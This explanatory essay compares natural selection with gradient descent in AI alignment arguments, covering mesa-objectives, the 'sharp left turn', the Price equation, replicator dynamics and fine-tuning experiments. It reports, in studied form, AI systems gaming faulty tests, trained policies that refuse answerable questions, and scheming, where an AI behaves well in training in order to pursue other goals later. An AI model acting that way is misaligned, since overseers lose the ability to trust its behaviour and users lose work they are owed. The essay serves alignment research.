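# Which features of natural selection carry over to gradient descent in arguments about AI alignment

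## Natural selection, gradient descent and the two arguments that compare them

Natural selection adapts populations of living things to their surroundings. Engineers use gradient descent to train most modern artificial intelligence (AI). Both processes work through small changes and without foresight, and writers on AI risk have drawn two warnings from this similarity. The first, the inner-goal argument, is that an AI may not adopt the goal its developers trained it for, just as few people today aim to leave many descendants even though natural selection favoured ancestors who did. The second, the capability-jump argument, is better known as the "sharp left turn". It holds that AI abilities may rise as suddenly as human abilities did in the recent past, and outpace work on alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

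### Natural selection

Natural selection is a change in the frequency of heritable traits that occurs because carriers of different traits leave different numbers of descendants. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) finds the same core requirements in the many short summaries that biologists and philosophers have given: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants differ in fitness. Fitness here means the relative rate at which a type leaves descendants. Inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on relatives who share its genes.

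The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses the example of wolves whose long legs let them catch prey by a narrow margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wolf in ten has long legs, that pups take after their parents, and that long-legged wolves raise an average of 2.2 pups to adulthood while the others raise 2. Long-legged wolves then make up about 10.9 percent of the next generation and, at the same rates, about 93 percent after fifty generations. The process doesn't require any wolf to know about it or want it. New variants come from mutation and from the mixing of parental genes. Survivors pass on a genome, from which each pup grows a body and a brain that goes on to learn for itself.

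### Gradient descent

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights and useless outputs. A second function, the loss, measures how far each output falls from the desired one, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

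For example, a simple network might have a single weight and multiply its input by that weight. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent increases the weight by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. This raises the output to 3.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero.

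Training a real network requires a slope for every weight at once. Backpropagation computes these slopes by starting from the loss and working backwards through the network's layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. For a large language model, this means computing billions or trillions of slopes for each batch of text, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

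Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions this penalty.

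### The inner-goal argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the most careful statement of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is for from what the system itself pursues. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. A planning program does search, comparing possible plans and picking the one that scores highest by some internal standard. They worry that training may produce a network that also searches, using an internal standard that no programmer wrote. They call the training criterion the "base objective" and the network's own standard the "mesa-objective".

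A policy is a way of turning situations into actions. Training picks the weights whose policy has the highest expected score under the base objective. The network, if it plans perfectly, picks the policy with the highest expected score under its inner goal. Training therefore scores the policy without directly comparing the two objectives.

With the later versions by Yudkowsky and Soares added in, the argument has five premises:

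1. Training, like natural selection, alters a system according to how it behaves and not according to what it pursues.
2. In the training environment, many different inner goals produce behaviour that scores about equally well.
3. The search tends to reach proxies first: goals that go with the criterion during training and that an agent can pursue without understanding the criterion.
4. A more capable agent later meets options that training did not contain, and some of these satisfy the proxy while failing the criterion.
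5. Human evolution is a case of all this. Selection for fitness produced people who want food, sex, company and much else, and who invented contraception.

The conclusion is that optimizing hard for X need not produce an agent that wants X.

The premise about behaviour comes close to describing current methods. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2022) observes that developers can compute a loss on a system's outputs but have no general way to put a chosen property inside the system or verify that it is there. To illustrate the premise that many goals score alike, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which goal the agent had learned, and the agent may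 not encounter one until training is over.

Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why the search should reach proxies first. One is that pursuing a proxy takes less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Another reason is the order in which parts of a mind develop. Early on, a goal that helps immediately will win out over one that helps only once the agent has a sophisticated model of the world. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with squirrels. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel brain could have linked stored nuts to spring mating, so natural selection could give them an urge to hoard but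 not a plan to hoard for the sake of mating.

In this argument, new options turn a small mismatch into a large one. A taste for sugar once led people to nourishing food. The book's example of a new option, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is sucralose, an invented sweetener that contains no energy. The same taste could lead people to sucralose once they had more control over what they ate.

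### Weak and strong forms

People use these premises to support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weak form of the inner-goal argument is that heavy optimization for X can produce an agent that wants something else, which one genuine case is enough to establish. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this. In a footnote, they call their comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny.

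The strong form holds that a mismatch in advanced AI is likely and severe. Yudkowsky defends it in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that humans are the only known case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence, and that their inner goals did not match the outer target. He also sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same mismatch in AI, because the first solutions that a realistic search finds will be proxies. He anticipates the reply that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than natural selection, and answers that its proponents rely on examples in which no general intelligence appeared. The book argues that a mismatch would probably be severe, because only a vanishingly small share of the inner goals that training could produce are compatible with human flourishing under all circumstances.

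Few people dispute the weak form. In Davis's dialogue, the pessimist says that training on a reward does not automatically yield an agent that pursues the reward, and the optimist agrees, calling the contrary view a dumb idea. They disagree about prediction. The optimist thinks that developers can learn which training setups produce which goals, and choose accordingly. The optimist also questions the description of the human case. Fitness is a summary of whatever got selected, and nobody says that a farmer who breeds cows for milk is "really" breeding them for fitness. If we describe natural selection the way we describe the farmer's breeding, it optimized humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do want most of those things. The strong form depends on a large mismatch between what humans were selected for and what they want, but how large that mismatch looks depends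 partly on which description one adopts.

### The capability-jump argument

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". Soares predicts that some AI system will at some point begin to generalize well enough, far enough outside its training, to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail "in the same stroke". Put as premises, with some support from *AGI Ruin*:

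1. Natural selection shaped brains slowly, and then one species gained abilities at a speed out of all proportion to the pace of selection.
2. Those abilities were general. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
3. General ability has a simple core that many kinds of training lead towards, because the world corrects false beliefs and failed plans in every domain.
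4. Goals have no such core. The same ability can serve almost any goal, and the world does not correct a goal that merely differs from the intended one.
5. AI training will eventually produce a system with general ability of this kind.

The conclusion is that the system's abilities will then spread quickly to new domains, but the good behaviour it learned earlier, which suited a weaker system with fewer options, will not.

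Soares points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity as measures on which humans with machines abruptly overtook every other animal. Yudkowsky adds that farming arrived some 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans and did not immediately stop human drives from serving reproductive fitness. He says a great deal of technology, including contraception, then came in a single burst. If AI followed that course, a long period of good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the AI would behave later. Soares also says the argument does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into ever more capable versions, because humans pulled ahead of other animals without redesigning their brains.

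The jump in ability and the failure of alignment are separate claims. A system that became vastly more able overnight would not be dangerous in the way Soares describes if it had the right inner goal. His argument therefore depends on something like the strong form of the inner-goal argument, plus a claim about speed. Soares's argument also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that an optimization process can produce a learner whose abilities grow much faster than the process itself could have built them. The strong form is that AI development will probably go this way and that alignment will break when it does. The human case supports the weak form, at least on evolutionary timescales. Soares lists objections to the strong form without arguing against them: natural selection was not an intelligent optimizer, humans may not stand so far above the evolutionary trend, and the decisive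 step may have been culture, which AI systems already draw on.

### A test for transfer

Both arguments are analogical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. The role of the similarities matters more than their number. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Mary Hesse held that in fruitful scientific analogies, causal relations connect the features within each domain.

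In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope applies a similar standard to the jump in human capabilities. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind that jump, and the mechanism is absent from AI development, then human evolution should have no weight in forecasts about AI. He compares this to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers learn nothing about their own cars from its safety record. Steven Byrnes takes a slightly different position in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate. Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof for claims about learning algorithms in general, but doubts that it can reveal how one specific algorithm will behave.

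These positions suggest that a feature of natural selection transfers to an argument if AI training has that feature and the argument's conclusion depends on it. AI training has no mating, but neither conclusion depends on mating, so its absence doesn't damage either argument. Lack of foresight transfers to the inner-goal argument because both processes lack foresight and the claim that a search reaches proxies first depends on this. An argument is damaged when its conclusion depends on a feature that AI training lacks. Because the strong form of an argument depends on more than the weak form does, a missing feature can defeat the strong form without defeating the weak one.

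Three differences are in dispute:

- Gradient descent works out how each weight contributed to the loss, whereas natural selection registers only how many descendants whole organisms leave.
- Natural selection changes a genome, which then has to guide the growth of a brain that learns, whereas gradient descent changes the weights of the trained network itself.
- People choose the training objective and the data and can revise both when they dislike the result, which is why *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* likens training to the work of a breeder.

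Several kinds of evidence bear on these differences. A mathematical derivation can prove that two processes obey the same equation under stated assumptions, but not that real animals or networks meet those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers can train the same language model once by gradient descent and once by random variation with selection, so that differences in the outcome come from the method. These experiments are weaker evidence about the goals of systems larger than those tested. Simulated evolution lets researchers alter one feature, such as the size of the genome, and rerun the whole history, though with creatures much simpler than any mammal. Animal breeders still work through the genome but choose the selection criterion themselves, which helps to separate the effects of the two. Both arguments start from the human record, which is a single case that nobody can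 rerun. Trained AI systems offer the most direct evidence because they require no analogy, although people still have to extrapolate from them to more capable successors.

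## What the Price equation and replicator dynamics say about both processes

Two equations that biologists use to describe how a population changes over one generation also describe how a network changes over one step of training. The Price equation splits the change in an average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The replicator equation gives the rate at which each competing type's share grows or shrinks. Both matter to the inner-goal argument because they show how a proxy can improve alongside the intended trait, and why two goals that lead to the same behaviour always get the same score.

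### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 and believed that selection also operates far outside biology. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the equation with a grocer's three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all three, which lowers the quality of each by 0.05, and takes the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 on the shelf to 0.85 in the basket. Choosing the best apple raises the average by 0.4, and handling lowers it by 0.05.

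The same bookkeeping works for a population. Suppose that type i makes up a share qᵢ of the parents and has trait value zᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is the factor by which its share grows, so its descendants make up a share qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ of the next generation. Those descendants have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is any change between parent and offspring. The derivation in Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from the change in the average and rearranges it:

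Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The first sum in the last line is the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Shares always add up to 1, so the average of w is 1, and the first sum is therefore the covariance of w and z, which measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. The second sum is the average of w times Δz. This gives the Price equation:

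Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

E is the average over the parents. The covariance is the selection term, and the other is the transmission term, which covers mutation and, in humans, culture.

For example, take three types with invented numbers, and suppose that offspring exactly resemble their parents, so that the transmission term is zero.

| Type | Share before | Fitness | Trait | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
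| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.431 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.259 |

Average fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16. Multiplying each type's share by its fitness and dividing by 1.16 gives the new shares. The average trait rises from 0.700 to 0.828. The covariance of fitness and trait gives the same result. The average of fitness times trait is 0.96, and the product of the two averages is 1.16 × 0.7 = 0.812, so the covariance is 0.148. Because average fitness is 1.16 and not 1, we divide the covariance by 1.16, which gives a rise of 0.128.

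Average relative fitness is 1 in every generation, so unlike a training loss, it can never improve. Frank (2017) explains in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* that every gain selection produces in relative fitness comes with an equal loss, because the competition has improved too. A training loss measures outputs against a standard outside the network, so it can keep falling as the network improves.

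### Frank's force-metric-bias law

In the example, no individual changed, and the average rose only because the shares changed. Training usually involves just one network, so there are no shares to change, and the equation needs another form to describe gradient descent.

The covariance of fitness with a trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.61 and the slope for relative fitness is 0.209, so the product is again 0.128. The response to selection therefore depends on how much the trait varies and how strongly fitness depends on it. With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances, and the slope becomes a list f, whose entries show how fitness depends on each trait while the others stay fixed. The selection term is then Mf. Biologists call this the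 Lande equation, and animal breeders use a related equation for a single trait, the breeder's equation.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to a general law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or weights. The force f pushes towards better performance, and the metric M rescales that push in each direction. The bias b covers systematic changes that do not come from the force, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. To get from a population to a single network, Frank imagines the variation in the population shrinking towards zero. The slope of the best-fitting line then becomes the derivative. The population no longer supplies M, so M has to come from the design of the training algorithm.

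The terms read as follows for natural selection, for plain gradient descent, and for Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent.

| Term | Natural selection | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Variances and covariances of the traits | The step size, equal for all weights | The step size, divided by the typical size of each weight's recent slopes |
| f | How fitness depends on each trait | The downhill slope of the loss for each weight | The downhill slope of the loss for each weight |
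| b | Changes in transmission, such as biased mutation | None | Momentum from earlier steps |
| ξ | Chance | Sampling error, if each step uses part of the data | Sampling error, if each step uses part of the data |

In the one-weight network described earlier, M was the step size of 0.05 and f was 16, so the weight moved by 0.8. Adam would also keep running averages of the weight's slope and of the squared slope. The average slope adds momentum, which moves a weight further in the direction that recent steps have mostly taken. The average squared slope shortens the steps of weights whose slopes are large or erratic.

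The law puts natural selection and gradient descent in the same form, but M has a different origin in each. In nature, M is whatever variation a population happens to have. If all the wolves in a population had legs of the same length, selection could not lengthen them, however much longer legs would help. Strong selection also reduces the variation it depends on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. In gradient descent, an engineer sets M, and a weight moves whenever the loss slopes in its direction. Because gradient descent assigns credit to every weight, training does not have to wait for a useful variant to appear.

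### Replicator dynamics and policy gradient

The replicator equation describes competing types in continuous time. If type i has share pᵢ and fitness rᵢ, and average fitness is r̄, then

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A type's share grows when the type does better than average, and it grows faster when the share is already larger. The derivation of the Price equation used the same rule for whole generations, where each share changed by qᵢ(wᵢ − 1).

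Reinforcement learning can follow this equation exactly. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with any of several behaviours. It holds a score yᵢ for each one, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get a probability pᵢ. Engineers call this conversion softmax, and language models use it to choose each token. If behaviour i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Policy gradient methods change the scores in the direction that most increases r̄. Calculus gives the slope of r̄ with respect to each score:

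slope for yᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Plain policy gradient moves each score in proportion to this slope. The same change in a score can alter the probabilities a lot or hardly at all, so natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by the change in the probabilities. It does this by multiplying the slopes by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) works through the algebra. For a softmax policy, the list of slopes equals the Fisher matrix times the list of rewards, so multiplying by the inverse cancels the matrix and each score rises at the rate rᵢ. Under softmax, each probability changes at pᵢ times the difference between the rate at which its own score rises and the average rate across scores. That equals pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which is the replicator equation with reward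 in place of fitness.

The match also holds for discrete steps. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each step of natural policy gradient multiplies the probability of an action by e^(step size × value of the action), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is equivalent to one generation of selection with the exponential as fitness. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, follows close to the same rule. In *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), an idealized PPO update becomes the replicator equation as its steps become very small, with estimates of each action's value as fitness.

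Under plain policy gradient, scores move at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), and softmax multiplies by pᵢ again when it converts them into probabilities. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identify this extra factor of pᵢ, the behaviour's own probability, as the difference between policy gradient and replicator dynamics. The factor has little effect on common behaviours but slows the growth of rare ones.

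In an example with two behaviours, the good one earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0. Under the replicator equation, the good behaviour takes 4.6 units of time to grow from a probability of 1 in 100 to one half, and 6.9 units if it starts at 1 in 1,000. Under plain policy gradient, it takes 54 and 506 units. Raising the step size speeds up either method, so it is more informative to compare how much longer each method takes when the behaviour starts out rarer. Starting ten times rarer takes about 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and more than nine times as long under plain policy gradient.

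This becomes a practical problem when the reward changes after training has made a behaviour rare. Hennes and colleagues demonstrated it with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 percent of rounds and tails for the rest. Plain policy gradient had made tails improbable by the time of the switch, so it was slow to recover. When they added a third action that always lost, the player's shortfall against the best single action grew in proportion to the length of the game. Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps, had a constant shortfall. The researchers then changed one line of the gradient method to remove the extra factor. They tested both versions with neural networks on three card games, reversing the rewards at intervals, and the changed version came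 closer to optimal play in all three.

The third disputed difference between evolution and training is that people can revise the training objective. These results imply that correcting a faulty reward helps only if the trained model shows the right behaviour often enough for the new reward to reinforce it.

The slow start can also make training look sudden to someone who tests the model only occasionally. In the case that begins at 1 in 1,000, the good behaviour spends 89 percent of those 506 units below a probability of 1 in 100 and then quickly becomes dominant. Soares's argument concerns a different kind of jump, since it draws on human abilities that grew much faster than selection could have built them. Here the training process produces the whole change, and it only makes common a behaviour the model already had.

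### How a proxy rises with the intended trait

The off-diagonal entries of M describe how traits vary together, and they matter most for proxies. Suppose there are two traits, the intended one and a proxy, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. Only the intended trait affects the score, so the force is 0.1 on the intended trait and 0 on the proxy:

M = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], f = (0.1, 0)

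change in the intended trait = 1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10

change in the proxy = 0.9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.09

The proxy contributes nothing to the score but rises almost as fast as the intended trait. If M and f stayed the same for ten steps, the intended trait would rise by 1.0 and the proxy by 0.9, and an observer who saw only these averages could hardly tell which one the process had favoured.

In a population, the covariance arises because some genes affect both traits or because the genes behind them tend to be inherited together. Plain gradient descent may also link the traits of behaviour that the inner-goal argument is about, such as how readily an agent approaches a door or a red object, because each trait depends on many weights at once. Its M, which has the same step size for every weight and zeros everywhere else, rules out covariance only between individual weights.

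The step from weights to traits is short. *Price's equation for neural networks* considers any property of a network, for instance how it labels one image or how an agent acts in one situation. Each property has its own gradient, a list of how much the property would change if each weight moved slightly. When training moves the weights, the property changes by the sum of these sensitivities multiplied by the movements. If the score depends on the weights through a set of properties, the chain rule gives

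change in property i = step size × Σₖ (gradient of i · gradient of k) × (dependence of the score on k)

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. These inner products take the place of M, and the post calls them the "neural tangent covariance". Two properties covary in a network when they depend on the same weights in the same direction.

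A network with two weights can reproduce the numbers above. Suppose the intended trait depends only on the first weight, with a slope of 1, and the proxy depends on both, with slopes of 0.9 and 0.436. The inner products of these slopes are then 1 for the intended trait with itself, 0.9 for the intended trait with the proxy, and about 1 for the proxy with itself. If rewarding the intended trait exerts a force of 0.1 and the step size is 1, gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The intended trait therefore rises by 0.10 and the proxy by 0.09.

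In this example, gradient descent assigned exact credit to every weight. It left the second weight unchanged because that weight did nothing for the intended trait. The proxy still rose because it also depends on the first weight. Exact credit therefore doesn't guarantee that training will leave proxies unchanged, which limits how strongly the first disputed difference counts against the inner-goal argument. We would need experiments to find out how often real networks share weights between a goal and its proxies.

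A developer who notices the proxy can penalize it, but because the proxy covaries with the intended trait, the penalty also slows progress on that trait. Holding the proxy still requires a force of −0.09 on it. The intended trait then changes by 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.019, which is 81 percent less progress than without the penalty. With a weaker penalty of −0.05, the proxy still rises by 0.04 a step, even though training now acts directly against it. Changing M sacrifices less progress, and an engineer, unlike natural selection, can do it deliberately, for example by using training data in which the intended trait and the proxy require different behaviour.

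Each diagonal entry of M, the inner product of a gradient with itself, measures how easily training can change the corresponding property. A simple case in the discussion below the post has one weight controlling the probability p that an agent acts, which makes the entry p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.5 it is 0.0625, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.0001, more than 600 times smaller. This is another form of the extra factor in plain policy gradient. The post itself gives the example of an agent that has just started to earn reward for approaching juice it sees. If the agent almost never approaches juice, the reward can barely change how often it does.

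The derivation assumes that training uses the exact gradient and takes very small steps. The inner products change as the weights move, so two traits that covary early in training may not covary later.

### Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training

A proxy that rises along with the intended trait may produce slightly different behaviour, in which case differences in score can eventually separate the two. In the limiting case, two goals produce identical behaviour on every training input. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, for example, every door is red, so an agent that wants doors and an agent that wants red things take the same path every time.

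In the Price equation for a population that contains only these two kinds of agent, let z be 1 for the agents that want red things and 0 for the agents that want doors. Both kinds behave the same way, so both have a relative fitness w of 1. Because w doesn't vary, Cov(w, z) = 0 and selection doesn't change the share of either kind. Only chance or the transmission term can change the shares, for instance if mutation turns one goal into the other more often than the reverse.

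Gradient descent leads to a similar result by a different mechanism. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on all the training data have the same loss. Their gradients may differ during training because their weights differ. But if both have reached the lowest possible loss, both gradients are zero, and training does not move from one network to the other. The network developers end up with depends on where training started and which properties were easiest to change.

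In both processes, the bias of the search determines which goal emerges when several score alike, though the biases may differ. An animal that thinks harder burns more energy, so under natural selection an elaborate goal will score slightly worse than a simple urge that produces the same actions. The usual training loss does not penalize computation inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues' point about the stubbed toe, that caring directly about pain takes less computation than working out its effect on reproduction, therefore has a more obvious basis in animals than in networks.

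The replicator equation and plain policy gradient also differ when two behaviours earn equal rewards. Under the replicator equation, their ratio stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain policy gradient on a softmax policy, the ratio shifts further towards the behaviour that started out more common, provided that both earn the highest reward available and something else earns less. Both scores rise, but the extra factor makes the score of the more probable behaviour rise faster. A small initial advantage in probability can thus become large during reinforcement learning, even though both behaviours earn the same reward.

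One of their experiments comes close to testing this. They fine-tuned a small language model on answers from three invented policies for multiple-choice questions, each marked with a year. The first policy answered questions marked up to 2024 and refused all later ones. The second answered up to 2025, and the third up to 2026. The first policy supplied 80 percent of the transcripts, the second 15 percent and the third 5 percent, and each answer revealed which policy had produced it. They then used reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025. The second and third policies both answer these questions, so the reward favored neither over the other.

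After this training, the model followed the second policy 81 percent of the time and the third, which would also have answered the 2026 questions, at most 19 percent. If the model had exactly reproduced the original mixture, the replicator equation would have kept these two policies at 3 to 1, so the second could not have passed 75 percent. Plain gradient ascent on three softmax scores would have taken the second to about 97 percent by the time the first had fallen to 1 percent. The observed figure lies between these, but fine-tuning reproduced the mixture only roughly (the first policy began at 78 percent rather than 80), so the result does not show which rule the model followed. It does show that the starting proportions determined which of two equally rewarded policies prevailed. A second round of training, on 2026 questions, moved the model to the third policy 96 percent of the time.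 Accuracy on 2027 questions, which no policy answered, stayed at zero throughout.

In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built two policies into a model. The Alice policy answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and the Bob policy did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After fine-tuning, the model followed each policy about half of the time. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent and reduced accuracy on the B questions from 40 percent to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, since they were the same as the A questions, but training had selected the Alice policy, which refused them. The researchers describe the setting as artificial, and because they built in the policies themselves, the experiments show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of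 how often they arise on their own.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the same reasoning to the goals of future AI systems. They ask which motivations would make an AI behave in ways that increase those motivations' influence over the trained system. Three kinds do equally well in their simplified model of training. The first is wanting reward, or something that leads directly to being selected. The second, which they call scheming, is wanting some long-term outcome and behaving well in training in order to pursue it later. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. AIs with these different motivations would look the same in training but could act very differently afterwards.

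Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that the intended goal may score lower than an unintended one instead of tying with it. They consider a coding agent whose reward depends partly on passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that wants to write correct code fails the faulty tests and scores below an agent that wants tests to pass. A tie would be better for the developer, because the bias of the search could still favour the intended goal.

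The biases they list favour different outcomes. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. An agent that skips the reasoning from its long-term goal to its next action is faster, which favours simpler drives. Pretraining on human text, together with documents that describe the intended behaviour, may favour the intended goal. They also expect training to stop well short of the highest-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without finding ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. The equations allow for this, since the replicator equation only multiplies existing shares and so leaves a behaviour with zero share at zero.

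The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* cautions that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals, and that this reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those goals.

### The objection that the Price equation is an identity

The main objection to reasoning from the Price equation is that the equation cannot be wrong. The derivation defined fitness as the growth of a share and rearranged an average, without assuming anything about how living things work. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent.

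Frank discusses both criticisms and agrees that the equation is an identity, but argues that much of mathematics consists of rewriting one thing as another, and that a rewriting is valuable if it reveals relations that were hard to see before. Frank also concedes that the equation does not contain enough information to follow a population over several generations. In the example with three types, the average trait rose by 0.128 in the first generation. With the same fitness values, it rose by 0.136 in the second, because the change in shares also changed the covariance. Nobody could calculate the second figure from the first without knowing all the shares and fitness values.

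The force-metric-bias law has the same weakness. Frank describes it primarily as a way of dividing change into parts. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls it "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it can be used to label the parts of any training algorithm but not to determine whether a population could evolve that way. Grimmer's own derivation starts from an asexual population with mutation and selection. Such a population can evolve in the way stochastic gradient descent updates, provided the algorithm has the right kind of noise, but it can match Adam only if Adam's momentum term is changed. Frank's law fits Adam without that change. Fitting the law is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm resembles evolution, and stronger claims need proofs about particular kinds of mutation and selection.

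The objection shows that the Price equation alone cannot predict an AI's goals. If M and f can be chosen freely, the same law describes both a process in which the proxy changes quickly and one in which it never changes. Anyone using the law has to supply both terms from evidence.

The result about identical behaviour still holds, because it does not depend on M or f. It assumes only that the score depends on what a system does in training. That assumption is true of natural selection (if behaviour includes the energy an animal uses) and of the usual training losses, so the result supports the first premise of the inner-goal argument for both processes. Developers could avoid the result by scoring something other than behaviour, such as the network's internal workings, if they had a reliable way to read them.

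The result about proxies still holds conditionally. If two traits depend on shared weights in the same direction, training that rewards one will raise the other. This is easier to study in networks than in animals, because a biologist has to estimate M from many related individuals, while an engineer can compute the inner products directly from a single network for any two properties that can be written as functions of its outputs. A goal is harder to write as such a function than a behaviour is, particularly when the goal makes no difference to any output in training.

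The match between the replicator equation and natural policy gradient is a theorem about how probabilities change over time, so the charge of tautology does not apply to it. Its weakness is that it assumes each behaviour has its own score and the rewards stay fixed, whereas a language model produces all of its behaviours from the same weights. The theorem is still enough to show that reinforcement learning can act as selection among behaviours a model already has, which supports the weak form of the inner-goal argument. The strong form also depends on how many harmful goals score as well as the intended one in real training and how strongly the search favours them, and neither equation provides those numbers.

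## Proofs that mutation and selection can follow a gradient, and what they assume

The replicator equation describes only how the shares of existing variants change. Natural selection also needs mutation, which produces new variants whether or not they help. Several proofs show that blind mutation followed by selection can move a lineage, on average, in the direction gradient descent would compute. If that holds for real evolution, the lack of computed gradients in nature is not by itself a reason to expect evolved and trained systems to have different goals. But the proofs make assumptions that don't hold in living populations.

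### One parent and two offspring

The simplest derivation follows a lineage with one parent at a time. The parent's genome is a list of numbers x, and F(x) measures how well that genome suits its surroundings.

1. The parent divides into an exact copy of itself and a mutant with genome x + δ. The mutation δ is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction.
2. One of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of winning, W, depends only on how far its score exceeds the copy's, and a bigger advantage never lowers it.
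3. If the copy wins, nothing has changed and the process repeats. When a mutant wins, its mutation counts as one step.

The probability of a particular step δ is therefore proportional to

(probability that δ arises) × W(F(x + δ) − F(x))

For a tiny mutation δ, the difference in score is very nearly δ · g, where g is the gradient of F, so only the part of the mutation along the gradient affects the outcome. Each mutation has a mirror image with the same part along the gradient and the opposite sideways part. The two are equally likely to arise and to win, so the sideways parts cancel in the average. An uphill mutation and its downhill opposite are also equally likely to arise, but the uphill one wins more often, so the average step points straight up the gradient.

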